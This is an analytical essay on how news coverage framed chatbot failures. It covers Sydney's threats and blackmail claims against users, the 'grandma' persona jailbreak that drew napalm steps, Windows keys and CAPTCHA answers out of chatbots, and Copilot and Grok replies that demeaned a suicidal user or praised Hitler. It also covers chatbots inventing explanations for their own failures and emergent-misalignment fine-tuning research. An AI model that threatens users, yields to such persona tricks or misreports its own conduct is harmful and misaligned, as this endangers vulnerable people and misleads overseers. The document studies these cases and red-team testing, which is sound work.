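On 17 February, Microsoft limited testers to five turns a session and 50 a day, counting a question and its reply as one turn. After the fifth turn, the user had to clear the conversation and start again. The company reported that the vast majority of users found their answer within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

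OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023) linked the limit to both the emotional replies and the leaks. The limit could help only with the emotional replies, since Liu's extraction began with a single message. Microsoft also changed the system prompt, telling the chatbot to end conversations when it disagreed with the user and not to discuss life, existence or sentience. Some users complained that the company had "lobotomized" Sydney, which implies that Sydney had a mind that could be damaged.

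Microsoft soon raised the limit to six turns and let users choose between "Precise", "Balanced" and "Creative" tones. It later allowed 30 turns a session and 300 a day, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*. A cap on turns restricts the conditions under which a model misbehaves but doesn't change the model, and some users still brought Sydney back with special prompts.

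### The case that Sydney had a disposition

The declaration of love came from one conversation, so it can't establish a stable tendency on its own. The best evidence for such a tendency is the hostile replies, which several people received without asking for hostility. Mowshowitz's *AI #1* (2023) collected many of these replies. My Modern Met reproduced a tweet by Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, who wrote that the chatbot had threatened to kill him "for exposing its plans" to Roose.

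| User | What preceded the reply | What the chatbot wrote | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Hagen | He had posted its rules, and asked what it knew about him | That he was a potential threat | TIME |
| Someone asking about the second *Avatar* film | The chatbot had the year wrong | That it was still 2022 and the film was not out | Stratechery |
| O'Brien | A long conversation about coverage of the chatbot | Insults, and comparisons with Hitler and Stalin | GBH |
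| Lazar | Talk of exposing its plans | That it could blackmail, hack and ruin him, in messages it then deleted | TIME |
| Thompson | He called it a girl and would not apologise | That he was not a good person and that it would report him | Stratechery |

The people and the wording differed, but the replies had a similar wounded and threatening style. ChatGPT offers a rough comparison, since it also ran on an OpenAI model but had a reputation for being much less argumentative. The behaviour also predated the publicity. In November 2022 a person using a test version complained on Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot called Sydney, which had apparently answered a threat to report it with "You are irrelevant and doomed". There were no news stories about Sydney at that point, so the chatbot could not have copied the reply from them.

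One reply to this argument is that people posted the conversations that shocked them, and nobody counted how many users asked about a film or disputed a fact and got a polite answer. Thompson's failed attempts to reproduce the behaviour suggest that it was erratic, as does the fact that his question about von Hagen produced a friendly description while von Hagen's own question produced a threat.

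Another reply is that most of these users had given the chatbot some cue to quarrel. Tangermann made this point in a headline, *Microsoft's Bing AI Now Threatening Users Who Provoke It*. Bing could also search the web, so a conversation with von Hagen or O'Brien could bring in text about people exposing or criticising the chatbot, giving the model material for an aggrieved character. The defensive language also had a source in the system prompt. The chatbot repeatedly told Thompson that its rules were "confidential and permanent", the exact words of the leaked instructions.

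These objections weaken the case but don't defeat it. If a chatbot escalates ordinary disagreements into threats, it has a disposition to do so, whatever the cause. Microsoft partly conceded this when it wrote that the model tended to reflect a user's tone. The conversations from February 2023 support a modest version of the claim, that Bing Chat was unusually prone to emotional and combative replies, especially when the conversation turned to the chatbot itself.

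They don't support the claim that Sydney had a lasting love for Roose or hatred of O'Brien. The same system produced devotion for one reporter and insults for another, and it also played Venom, Fury and Riley. Its other statements about itself could be unreliable too. It told a journalist from The Verge that it had spied on Microsoft employees through their webcams, but TIME noted that there was no evidence of this.

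Thompson suggested that the model had settled into a character familiar from the internet, someone talented and under-appreciated who "constantly feels disrespected". Consistent with that idea, a Twitter user showed in August 2024 that Llama 3.1, a separate model made by Meta, could produce a rant about Roose in Sydney's style. Llama had presumably learned to imitate Sydney from text about the affair.

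## The grandma exploit (2023)

The grandma exploit was a jailbreak in which users asked a chatbot to speak as their late grandmother, who had supposedly told them something forbidden at bedtime. In April 2023 it got Clyde, a chatbot on the messaging service Discord, to give instructions for making napalm. As with DAN, a user supplied a character and the model played it. But reporters described the exploit as a trick that worked on a product, and in the stories discussed here, none of them suggested that Clyde secretly wanted to make napalm.

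### Clyde's bedtime story

Discord announced its chatbot Clyde in March 2023. AI Business' *Discord Gets a ChatGPT-Style Chatbot Named Clyde* reported that it ran on OpenAI's models and that Discord had around 150 million monthly active users. At first, only some of Discord's communities, called servers, were to test Clyde. According to PC Gamer's *Discord is injecting AI into every server, starting with ChatGPT*, the company planned to add it to all of them eventually.

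On 17 April a Twitter user called Annie posted a conversation with Clyde. Redact's *Will Discord’s Conversation Summaries Get Binned Like Clyde?* names the account as @_annieversary, but Kotaku's *People Are Using A ‘Grandma Exploit’ To Break AI* credits a post on Mastodon. Clyde, playing the grandmother, greeted the user fondly, listed ingredients, warned that napalm was dangerous and ended with "Love you lots".

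Others soon tried variations. One person got ChatGPT to write a film scene in which a grandmother recites the code for a malicious program. Another asked Clyde for a cartoon episode about napalm. Clyde refused at first, but wrote the episode when the person presented it as a warning.

Kotaku told readers that ChatGPT was "willing to share the secrets of napalm", although both of its napalm examples came from Clyde. The person who posted the ChatGPT film scene had written that the trick didn't work on ChatGPT at first. The error affects who gets the blame, because OpenAI trained the model behind Clyde but Discord chose to offer it to its users. Kotaku hardly considers Discord's part.

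Neither Kotaku nor Gizmodo Australia, which ran almost the same text, printed a comment from OpenAI or Discord. An August 2023 opinion piece in Deseret News, a Utah newspaper, cited a report in the Independent that OpenAI said it had fixed the loophole. Discord shut Clyde down on 1 December 2023, according to Stealth Optional's *Discord AI Clyde is going offline in December*. Redact, a company that sells software for deleting old posts, speculates that the napalm conversation and other embarrassments contributed to the closure, but Discord had said only that Clyde was an experiment.

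### Windows keys and a locket

On 16 June 2023 a Twitter user called Sid posted that ChatGPT, playing the same grandmother, had also produced product keys for Windows. This suggested that OpenAI had not blocked the character, even if it had blocked the napalm request by then. The tweet drew more than 12 million views, according to Laptop Mag's *Is ChatGPT is handing out free Windows license keys?*, and Neowin's *ChatGPT and Google Bard used to generate working (kind of) Windows 10* reported that the trick worked on Google's chatbot too.

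In the autumn, Bing Chat refused to read a CAPTCHA, a distorted word that websites use to keep out automated programs, for Denis Shiryaev. He then pasted the same image into a picture of a locket and described it as a keepsake from a dead grandmother, without asking the chatbot to play her. Bing Chat read out the word and offered condolences, according to Dark Reading's *Bing Chat LLM Tricked Into Circumventing CAPTCHA Filter* (2023).

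Reporters did check the Windows keys. In the Independent article *ChatGPT ‘grandma exploit’ gives users free keys for Windows 11*, Cuthbertson (2023) called them "working licence keys". But Laptop Mag pointed out that they were generic keys, and Digital Trends explained that these could install or upgrade Windows but left some features limited, so the chatbot had given away much less than the headlines implied.

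Nobody checked the napalm recipe in the same way. Kotaku treated it as real, leaving out the ingredients and warning that anyone who experimented with them would probably end up in an emergency room, though the same article described chatbots' answers as only "relatively accurate". A reporter can't sensibly test a firebomb the way they can try a product key, but a chemist could have read the answer, and anyone could have looked for the same information in public sources. PC Gamer's *It's surprisingly easy to trick an AI chatbot* made that second comparison with a different jailbreak and found nothing beyond what a quick Google search would give. Annie's screenshot is good evidence that a safeguard failed, but without such a check it is poor evidence that anybody learned how to make a weapon.

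### Comic and alarmed versions

Most of the coverage was cheerful. Kotaku illustrated its story with a smiling old woman in front of flames and called the results "hilarious yet concerning". TechSpot wrote that Sid had to "outsmart the chatbot" and that, "hilariously enough", it worked. Cuthbertson used "hack" and "workaround". Hackaday's *Social Engineering Chatbots With Sad-Sob Stories, For Fun And Profit* took the term "social engineering" from security, where it means conning people into giving up passwords or access.

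Deseret News wrote about the "evil grandma trick" with alarm and went on to discuss ChaosGPT, a bot that somebody had instructed to destroy humanity, and the open letter in which Elon Musk and others asked for a pause in AI development.

The table codes four of the stories by problem, cause, blame and remedy. The stories cover three different uses of the grandma exploit, so they differ partly because the chatbot had produced different things. BGR's story is *ChatGPT Prompts Now Let You Generate Free Windows 11 Keys*.

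| Story | Problem | Cause | Blame | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kotaku, napalm | Chatbots give out dangerous recipes | Users ask them to pretend to be someone else | Hardly anyone; the users are "clever" | None stated |
| Deseret News, napalm | Flaws that makers may never fully cover | A trick, and an industry too competitive to pause | Companies, and a society that neglects its morals | Regulation, though the writer doubts it will be enough |
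| BGR, Windows keys | ChatGPT assists with illegal activity | A silly prompt that gets past OpenAI's protections | Users who abuse it, and OpenAI's product | Users should refrain and OpenAI should close the loophole |
| Dark Reading, CAPTCHA | Bing Chat solves a test it should refuse | A false story that changes the image's context | Nobody explicitly | Stronger protections from Microsoft |

All four articles treat the exploit as a security flaw, though Kotaku's is close to a joke. BGR came nearest to criticising the model itself when it wrote that ChatGPT "should be smarter than this", but that is a complaint about competence. Deseret News had the most frightening material, and it still asked about security: whether anyone can close every loophole.

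### Why nobody looked for a hidden mind

A reporter can't easily present a recipe as a confession, because it has no speaker and reads much the same whoever wrote it. In a feature on DAN for Inverse, Pero described DAN's help with drugs and car theft as "illegal advice", but attributed a sweary remark about not caring to the chatbot "in its own words". Pero treated only the first-person remark as a statement by ChatGPT, although the same character produced both.

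Clyde's answer included a declaration of love along with the recipe. Sydney's declaration had unsettled Kevin Roose two months earlier, but Kotaku quoted Clyde's as part of the joke. Bing Chat also used the first person in its condolences to Shiryaev, which Dark Reading called "heartfelt" while making clear that the loss was imaginary. So first-person statements from a chatbot don't by themselves lead to stories about a hidden mind.

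A recipe doesn't rule out a psychological reading either. Huxiu's *你忽悠AI 的样子，颇有你老板忽悠你时的风采* (2026), a Chinese article whose title compares how people fool AI to how their bosses fool them, retells a test by the security firm Mindgard. Over 25 turns, the tester used flattery and induced doubt to get Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write instructions for an explosive. The article describes Claude as confused, grateful and guilty, but it bases this on Claude's displayed reasoning, which was full of first-person remarks, rather than on the instructions. It also presents Claude as a victim of manipulation and doesn't suggest that Claude had wanted a bomb all along.

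People sometimes talk about hidden depths in response to pictures, too. In July 2026, Malwarebytes quoted a Mindgard researcher on "the very dark side of what is underneath" ChatGPT's image filters, but the researcher meant the images ChatGPT had learned from.

The grandmother's kindness explains less than it seems to about why news coverage treated the jailbreak as a security flaw rather than a sign of a hidden mind. In 2024 a user called Pliny the Prompter released a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o named "Godmode", advertised as "unchained". It swore and gave napalm instructions without any kindly persona, yet Tom's Hardware's *'Godmode' GPT-4o jailbreak released by hacker* still called it an exploit and a hack. Deseret News described the grandmother as "evil" but did not conclude that ChatGPT was evil.

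Whether readers could mistake the character for the chatbot's real self probably mattered more. DAN's script described an AI that had escaped its limits, and Sydney was Microsoft's name for its chatbot, so readers could take either one for the real AI behind the polite manner. The grandmother was a dead woman, so she couldn't be the chatbot's real self. Kotaku also printed the request beside the answer, which made it clear that the user had asked for the character.

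By 19 April, two days after Annie's post, a Twitter user was already joking about "your Grandma Exploit" in a tweet that Gizmodo Australia embedded. The name helped focus headlines on users, because an exploit is something people use. A headline about one tends to begin with people, as Kotaku's did. DAN, by contrast, is a proper name, so a writer can give it opinions or a dark side. Kotaku had covered DAN in February under a headline about ChatGPT becoming "more reckless", which describes the chatbot's character.

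But the word "exploit" can't fully explain why the coverage treated the grandma prompt as a security issue. Deseret News called it a "trick" and Hackaday called it "social engineering", and both still treated it that way. Users had called DAN a jailbreak, which is also a word for a technique, yet newspapers ran "evil twin" headlines. Timing may also have mattered, because a chatbot playing a character was less surprising by then. Metz's feature on jailbreaking as a hobby had appeared nine days before Annie's post, and Kotaku remarked that ChatGPT was already "no stranger" to such things.

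These explanations overlap too much to separate using only a handful of stories. The obviousness of the fiction explains the most, including why reporters didn't comment even on "Love you lots". The recipe also gave them no opinion or wish to attribute to anyone. A proper test would need coverage of a grandmother persona that gave views on humanity, or of a DAN persona that gave only recipes.

### How incident databases filed it

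The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects news reports about harm from AI. Its entry on the grandma exploit is titled *Discord's AI Chatbot Clyde Tricked into Sharing Dangerous Instructions via 'Grandma Exploit'*. Software wrote the entry's summary and reasons, which carry a notice that they should not be treated as the official views of the OECD or its members.

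The monitor separates incidents, in which an AI system has led to harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could. It filed the grandma exploit as an incident. The stated reasoning was that people could come to harm if someone used the information maliciously, and that the "dissemination of dangerous knowledge" was a harm that had already happened. The entry lists physical injury among the types of harm but identifies nobody who was injured.

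That second step is weak. Spreading a recipe does harm only if the recipe is roughly right and tells people something they couldn't easily find, and the press hadn't established either. "Hazard" would have been the better label under the monitor's own distinction. The entry also gives "prompt injection attacks" as the cause, but this was a jailbreak by Willison's definitions, since Clyde's own user wrote the request and no outsider's text got into the conversation.

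The AI Incident Database has entries on DAN and Sydney but appears to have none on the grandma exploit used on Clyde. This may only reflect which news stories people submitted.

A flaw can be listed in a register of vulnerabilities without anyone deciding whether it caused harm. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the repair of software flaws, has published notes on later jailbreaks. In January 2025 it recorded one that affected ChatGPT and said its staff had reproduced it. In a note on jailbreaks that worked on several companies' chatbots, CERT/CC judged them "of low severity on their own" but warned that a motivated attacker could use them for weapons, drugs or malware. This approach suits the grandma exploit better than the OECD's because it records the weakness and leaves open what anyone could do with it.

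### The stock example

Security testers began to check for the exploit routinely. The documentation for garak, a free program that scans language models for weaknesses, has a section called "The grandma attack". Garak's tests use the grandmother character to request slurs, instructions for harmful substances and Windows keys. The documentation illustrates the method with a joke about a *Star Trek* villain's clearance codes, and links to Annie's post and the Independent's article.

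People who check models before release treat DAN and the grandma exploit as two versions of one weakness. The sample configuration in NVIDIA's *Auditing a Local NIM in Docker*, a tutorial on testing a model, runs the tests for both together. A 2026 page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, lists both under jailbreaks, separately from prompt injection and data leaks.

Researchers also kept using the grandma prompt. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) tried the napalm story on a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. In those steps, the model planned how to combine some technical content with a grandmother's comforting voice. The steps read like notes for a writing exercise and contained no sign of enthusiasm for napalm, though written reasoning isn't always a faithful record of how a model reaches its answer.

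By June 2026, the story had come to represent an earlier period of simpler jailbreaks. Huxiu grouped the "grandma loophole" with DAN as early tricks that companies soon patched, and by then the grandmother's bedtime stories were about bombs instead of napalm. The patching was less complete than Huxiu's account suggests, given the Windows keys of June 2023 and the reasoning model of 2025.

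## Companies that blamed the prompt: Copilot in 2024 and Grok in 2025

OpenAI and Discord said little in public about the grandma exploit. Other companies have explained their chatbots' misbehavior to reporters, often by saying that users had deliberately provoked it. Companies that say this are still describing a security flaw, but they shift most of the blame from themselves to the user.

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot with the manner of a young American woman. Tay was soon posting racist tweets and praise for Hitler, and Microsoft took it down in less than a day. In its first statement, quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, the company blamed "a coordinated effort by some users". The next day Peter Lee, a corporate vice-president, apologised in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), but still described a coordinated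 attack.

The explanation was partly right. Ethics Unwrapped's *IA y confianza* (2025), a case study from the University of Texas, notes that Tay had a "repeat after me" function, which made it easy to elicit offensive tweets. But it also describes a user tweeting that Jews had probably carried out the September 11 attacks, and Tay then stating this as fact. Users were responsible for the sentences they dictated, but Tay's other tweets owed more to how Microsoft had built it.

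### SupremacyAGI

In late February 2024, people on X and Reddit posted conversations in which Copilot, the successor to Bing Chat, called itself SupremacyAGI and demanded worship. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that matches people at most intellectual work.) Futurism ran a story, reposted by tuzarapost (2024), with a headline about a godlike "Alternate Personality" that wanted worshippers.

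The prompt supplied most of that personality. According to MacDailyNews' *Microsoft AI demands to be worshipped* (2024), the user complained about Copilot's supposed new name, SupremacyAGI, and about a legal duty to worship it. Copilot accepted both and added threats, including an army of drones and robots. Futurism acknowledged that generative AI was "susceptible to the power of suggestion".

Other headlines also described a being with wishes, while their articles pointed to the prompt. Windows Central's *Meet Microsoft Copilot's "evil twin," SupremacyAGI* reused The Washington Post's phrase for DAN, then called for guardrails and regulation. Creative Bloq's *Erm... it seems Microsoft's AI has fantasies of world domination* explained that users could "quite easily" convince Copilot that it was a god.

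Microsoft told Futurism, "This is an exploit, not a feature," according to HotHardware's *Microsoft's Copilot AI Calls Humans Children And Wants God-Like Worship*. The company added that it had taken precautions and was investigating. This was a fair answer to the headlines, because telling a chatbot that it is a god doesn't reveal what it thinks of itself. But "exploit" suggests some skill, and this one took a single message and no technical knowledge. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Exploit Causes Threatening and Manipulative Responses* (2024), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, went further, describing Copilot as "maliciously manipulated", though people who ask a chatbot to play a vain god are more likely to be doing it for fun than out of malice.

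### The dispute over Colin Fraser's question

Microsoft gave a similar answer about some much more serious conversations that week. In the Bloomberg story *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot*, Davalos and Bass (2024) reported that the data scientist Colin Fraser had asked Copilot whether he should "end it all". Copilot told him that he had a lot to live for. But later in the same reply, it suggested that perhaps he had nothing to live for and was not a worthy person, and it ended with a devil emoji.

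Microsoft said it had investigated the replies and strengthened its filters. It attributed them to "a small number of prompts" that users had deliberately written to get past its safeguards, and said people would not see such behaviour when using the service as intended. But Fraser told Bloomberg that there "wasn't anything particularly sneaky or tricky" about what he did.

The question as Bloomberg printed it supports Fraser. It doesn't assign Copilot a character or request cruelty, and someone in real distress might write much the same words. Microsoft's phrase "as intended" also makes its claim hard to disprove, because the company decides what use is intended. But Bloomberg quoted only one question, and a model's reply depends on everything earlier in the conversation, so settling the dispute would require the full session. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft's Copilot AI Tells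 User* identified Fraser as an employee of Meta, which makes competing models, a detail Bloomberg left out. His employer may bear on why he was testing Copilot, but not on whether the question was a trick.

Another user, who claimed to have post-traumatic stress disorder, asked Copilot to avoid emojis because they would cause "extreme pain". Copilot used one, apologised, used emojis three more times and then wrote that it did not care whether the user lived or died. This prompt was odder than Fraser's, and the user may well have been testing the chatbot, but no safeguard forbids asking it to avoid emojis. A plausible explanation is that the emojis made Copilot's reply read as if somebody callous had written it, and the model continued in that voice. If so, the user had not bypassed a filter, and the reply did not reveal any lasting cruelty in Copilot.

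Microsoft's version spread further than Fraser's denial. Bloomberg used the term "prompt injections" to explain the company's claim, although the term was not in the statement it quoted. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Chatbot Generates Harmful Responses to Sensitive Prompts* (2024) then recorded prompt injection as the cause of the replies. The Daily Dot described the emoji conversation, then quoted the "exploit, not a feature" line, which Microsoft had given Futurism about SupremacyAGI. Readers could easily conclude that the person asking for no emojis had used an exploit too.

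### MechaHitler and four explanations

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. When users of X, Musk's social network, tag Grok in a public thread, it replies there, so its mistakes are public. On 4 July 2025, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". On 8 July, it praised Hitler and called itself MechaHitler, a name from a video game.

Users contributed to some of these posts more than others, as NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) shows. In one thread, Grok claimed to identify a woman in a screenshot, accused her of celebrating the deaths of children in floods in Texas, and made an insinuation about the Jewish surname on the account it had tagged. When users asked what the comment meant, Grok answered with antisemitic stereotypes. Later, somebody asked a leading question about which historical figure would be best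 suited to "deal with this problem", and Grok named Hitler. NPR also found neo-Nazi accounts goading Grok into worse posts.

Musk wrote on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". Reporters disagreed about whom he was blaming. Engadget's *Elon Musk is trying to blame Grok's Nazi rants on rogue* (2025) took him to mean the users. In Variety's *Musk Addresses Grok AI Chatbot's Pro-Hitler Comments*, Spangler took him to mean that xAI's own changes had made Grok easy to manipulate. The post allows both readings, since "manipulated" implies a manipulator and "too compliant" describes a product defect. Musk also gives Grok a weak character by calling it eager to please, which is a mild form of the hidden-mind frame.

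Musk later combined the two, and PC Gamer quoted him blaming "a system prompt regression" that had let people manipulate Grok. On 12 July, xAI published a much more detailed account and an apology. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that an update on the night of 7 July had brought back old instructions and stayed active for 16 hours. xAI said it had run ablations, removing parts of the system to see which ones made a difference, and had traced the behaviour to three instructions, which Willison (2025) reproduced. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "politically correct" people, another to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

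Under these instructions, Grok would tend to reply hatefully to a hateful thread. By this account, users still supplied some of the hatred, but xAI had told Grok to match it. xAI's explanation is better than Musk's because it identifies a mechanism and fits the timing. It also accounts for posts that manipulation cannot explain, since Engadget noted that Grok had in some cases made Nazi references unprompted. However, xAI's statement included no results from the tests, so outsiders could not check them.

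xAI also insisted that the fault was "independent of the underlying language model". On the same day, according to Maginative, Musk complained of having spent hours trying to fix Grok's politics through the system prompt and finding "too much garbage" in the foundation model, the large model underneath. Both could be partly right, with the instructions triggering the posts and the model having learned the material from its training data. Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University, had already doubted that instructions alone were responsible. He was discussing another line, since deleted, that told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. If that line was all that had kept Grok in check, he told Engadget in *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, it "would be like attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape".

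xAI had a record of such explanations. In May 2025 it blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt after Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, and The Decoder reports that it had made a similar claim in February. These explanations blamed an employee, where Microsoft had blamed users.

### Chatbots quoted as their own spokesmen

Reporters also asked Grok what had happened, and got a different answer almost every time. It described the name MechaHitler as "pure satire". Asked about a post that read "Heil Hitler", it first denied writing the post and then, according to Engadget, blamed a troll who had exploited "a prompt injection vulnerability". It also mentioned an "unauthorized modification", the phrase xAI had used in May, so it may have been repeating news from then. That evening it blamed "an earlier model iteration", according to PolitiFact. CBS News found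 that Grok would admit its mistake about the woman in the screenshot and then repeat it, sometimes in the same conversation.

These answers have almost no value as evidence, because Grok had no access to an investigation and generated whatever explanation suited the question. Engadget pointed out that one answer resembled Musk's explanation, but the resemblance doesn't make either more credible.

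The confusion was worse because xAI published its own statements through the Grok account. PolitiFact attributed an 8 July post about removing "inappropriate posts" to Grok, while CBS attributed it to xAI. Gold's CNN story, *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, attributed the apology to the company, while KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) and The Blaze attributed it to the chatbot. In both cases, people at xAI had at least written the words.

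X users had been getting Grok to undress women and girls in photographs. On 2 January 2026, Reuters reported the chatbot's account of the problem as news in *Grok says safeguard lapses led to images of 'minors in minimal clothing'* (2026). Molloy (2026), in *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*, collected similar headlines, including one in Newsweek that began "Elon Musk's Grok Apologizes". The Daily Beast's headline, *Elon Musk's X Admits Grok AI Created Twisted Child Images*, presented the chatbot's text as a confession by the company.

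Grok wrote the apology because a user had asked for a "heartfelt" one. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) printed that request and a second post, in which Grok answered a request for "a defiant non-apology" by telling people who were upset to log off. Neither post showed what xAI thought. The company itself replied to Reuters with "legacy media lies".

*Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* (Ball, 2026) suggests that reporters saw the kind of official statement they were expecting. Reuters later amended its story, but other outlets had already adapted it. Molloy argues that such headlines are "a gift to tech companies", because the chatbot appears to take responsibility while its makers answer no questions. Outlets also reported repairs that nobody had announced. CNBC reported that Grok was "urgently fixing" the problem, but days later Wired counted at least 90 images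 of women in swimsuits or states of undress from Grok in under five minutes.

Lawyers have relied on chatbots in the same way. Ball describes a copyright complaint against Google that quotes an answer from Gemini, the company's chatbot, stating that a particular novel was in its training data. A model normally has no access to a list of its training data, so the answer proves little. The complaint's long word-for-word extracts from books are far better evidence.

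The practice has continued. In August 2026, users got Grok to repeat offensive text from their own X profiles, including a false accusation against Musk. International Business Times UK initially presented this as a rant by the chatbot in *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants 'ELON MUSK WATCHES CHILD PORN'* (2026), although the article explained that the words came from the profiles. Three days later it published *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026), which quoted the chatbot on the cause. This time the explanation was roughly correct, but the evidence for it came from the reporting on the profiles.

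### How unusual a prompt has to be

These cases suggest that a company can fairly blame the user for an answer if ordinary customers would be unlikely to write the prompt, and if the prompt supplied most of what was objectionable in the answer. The table applies this test to seven examples. In one, from November 2025, Grok kept flattering Musk, who blamed "adversarial prompting", PC Gamer reported. Some users had baited Grok with obscene questions, but The Daily Dot found that it also chose Musk over two professional quarterbacks when someone asked it to pick among them in a football draft.

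| Answer | What the user wrote | How much of the answer that explains |
|---|---|---|
| Grok repeats insults from profiles | The insults, and a request to repeat them | Nearly all |
| Copilot plays SupremacyAGI | The name and the duty to worship | The character, but not each threat |
| Copilot does not care if a user dies | An odd plea to avoid emojis | Little |
| Copilot tells Fraser he may be worthless | A question about ending it all | Almost none, unless earlier messages prepared it |
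| Grok recommends Hitler | A leading question in a hateful thread | The subject, but not the endorsement |
| Grok picks Musk as a quarterback | A choice of three men | Almost none |
| Grok undresses a woman in a photograph | A plain request to do so | The content, but not the lack of a refusal |

The companies' best argument is that screenshots are poor evidence. People can stage them, crop out the messages that set up an answer, or try fifty times and post the one shocking result. In *Users Report Terrifying Responses from Microsoft's Copilot, Raising Alarm Bells*, an International Business Times UK reporter could not get the replies that others had posted, just as Ben Thompson had failed to reproduce other people's conversations with Sydney. Messing also thought that Musk "isn't necessarily wrong" about manipulation, because it is hard to train a model to withstand every jailbreak, but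 he did not think manipulation explained all of Grok's posts.

This argument is weaker when the company holds the records. Microsoft could have said how many Copilot conversations went wrong and what preceded them, but its statement mentioned only "a small number of prompts". Rarity also doesn't show that users were trying to cause harm. A reply that one person in a million receives may still reach someone who is suicidal. The argument hardly applies to Grok, whose posts appeared on its own public account.

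Blaming the prompt is least convincing for the images. According to Etyang (2026), Musk said on 14 January 2026 that Grok did not generate images spontaneously and that "hacking" of prompts could sometimes produce unexpected results, which the company fixed at once. Masnick and Bode report that xAI has since sued a user over such images. The users who asked for them share the blame. But a CNN story carried by KEYT reported that AI Forensics, a European non-profit, had analysed 50,000 requests to Grok and found that words such as "her", "put", "remove" and "bikini" were common. Users do not need to hack a chatbot that accepts requests in those words. The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million Grok images of all kinds between 31 December and 8 January. X then limited image generation to paying users and later barred pictures of real people in revealing clothing, after which Grok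 largely ignored such requests.

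## "The Monster Inside ChatGPT" and what researchers find when safeguards are removed (2025–2026)

In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal ran an opinion piece titled "The Monster Inside ChatGPT", by Cameron Berg and Judd Rosenblatt of the AI company AE Studio. They argued openly that there was a hidden being, which most headlines about DAN, Sydney and Copilot had only hinted at, and they offered an experiment as evidence. The experiment repeated on a small scale a result that several research groups have since studied closely, so readers can check this claim in far more detail than they can check the earlier stories.

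### The ten-dollar test

Berg and Rosenblatt spent $10 on OpenAI's developer platform, where customers can fine-tune a model, or train it a little further on their own examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on a few examples of computer code with security holes. Then they asked it thousands of neutral questions about the futures it preferred for various groups of people. Al-Sibai reported in Futurism's *For $10, You Can Crack ChatGPT Into a Horrifying Monster* that the answers included back doors in the White House's computers, American technology companies collapsing to China's benefit, and the killing of ethnic groups.

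Not every answer was hostile. Hatred of Jewish people appeared about five times as often as hatred of Black people. Al-Sibai took this gap as a sign that OpenAI had suppressed some kinds of hatred more than others, but it could also reflect how much of each kind the training data contained.

Berg and Rosenblatt explained their results with the image of the shoggoth, the monster behind the Assistant. Genetic Literacy Project's *What is the Shoggoth?* (2023) describes the joke behind the image, that companies have had to train something frightening to act polite. Berg and Rosenblatt wrote that developers feed a model the entire internet until "an alien intelligence emerges through a learning process we barely understand". On this account, post-training adds a smiling mask, like the one Connor Leahy described to TIME, and training on a little bad code is enough to remove it.

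Berg and Rosenblatt gave the model extra training and then asked it ordinary questions. Al-Sibai attributed the results partly to "tricky prompting", but this was not a jailbreak, which changes only the prompt. The title "The Monster Inside ChatGPT" is also misleading, because the answers came from an altered copy and not from the ChatGPT that readers use. Researchers disagree about whether the extra training exposed harmful tendencies already in the model or created them.

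### Six thousand examples of insecure code

The original result came from Truthful AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues posted it in February 2025 as "Emergent Misalignment", and Nature published a later version in January 2026. A model is misaligned if its behaviour departs from the goals and values its developers intended. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the group had first been studying how well models can describe themselves. They fine-tuned a model on choices such as taking a 50% chance of $100 over a guaranteed $50. The model then described its approach to decisions as "bold", although the training examples never mentioned risk.

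Next, the researchers collected 6,000 requests for code and paired each with an answer that contained a security vulnerability and no warning about it. The model trained on these wrote insecure code, as expected. When the researchers asked it to rate the security of its code out of 100, it answered 15. It rated its own alignment at 40, and they looked further because of this low score.

Anna Sztyber-Betley, a computer scientist, suggested asking the model for a napalm recipe, and it refused. The researchers then tried harmless questions, such as what it wished for or what to do when bored. It sometimes answered that AI should enslave humans or that the user should take expired medication.

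The table gives the rates that Quanta reports for different models and kinds of extra training.

| Model | Extra training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | Almost never |
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | 20% on selected questions, 5.9% on a larger set |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Insecure code | Some, but fewer than GPT-4o |
| GPT-4o mini | Insecure code | None, unless the question asked for code |
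| Models trained to stop refusing | Answers to harmful requests | Far fewer than with insecure code, on innocent questions |
| Models at Imperial College London | Bad advice on medicine, finance or extreme sports | 40% |

The effect also appeared in open models, whose weights anyone can download. Fortune (2025) reports that it was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open Chinese model.

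Two further controls help explain the cause. Models did not become broadly misaligned when trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate reason, such as a security class. The code in the second control was as flawed as in the main experiment, so bad code alone cannot be responsible. The difference was that the assistant in the main experiment appeared to be giving people dangerous code without telling them, while in the control it was fulfilling a legitimate request.

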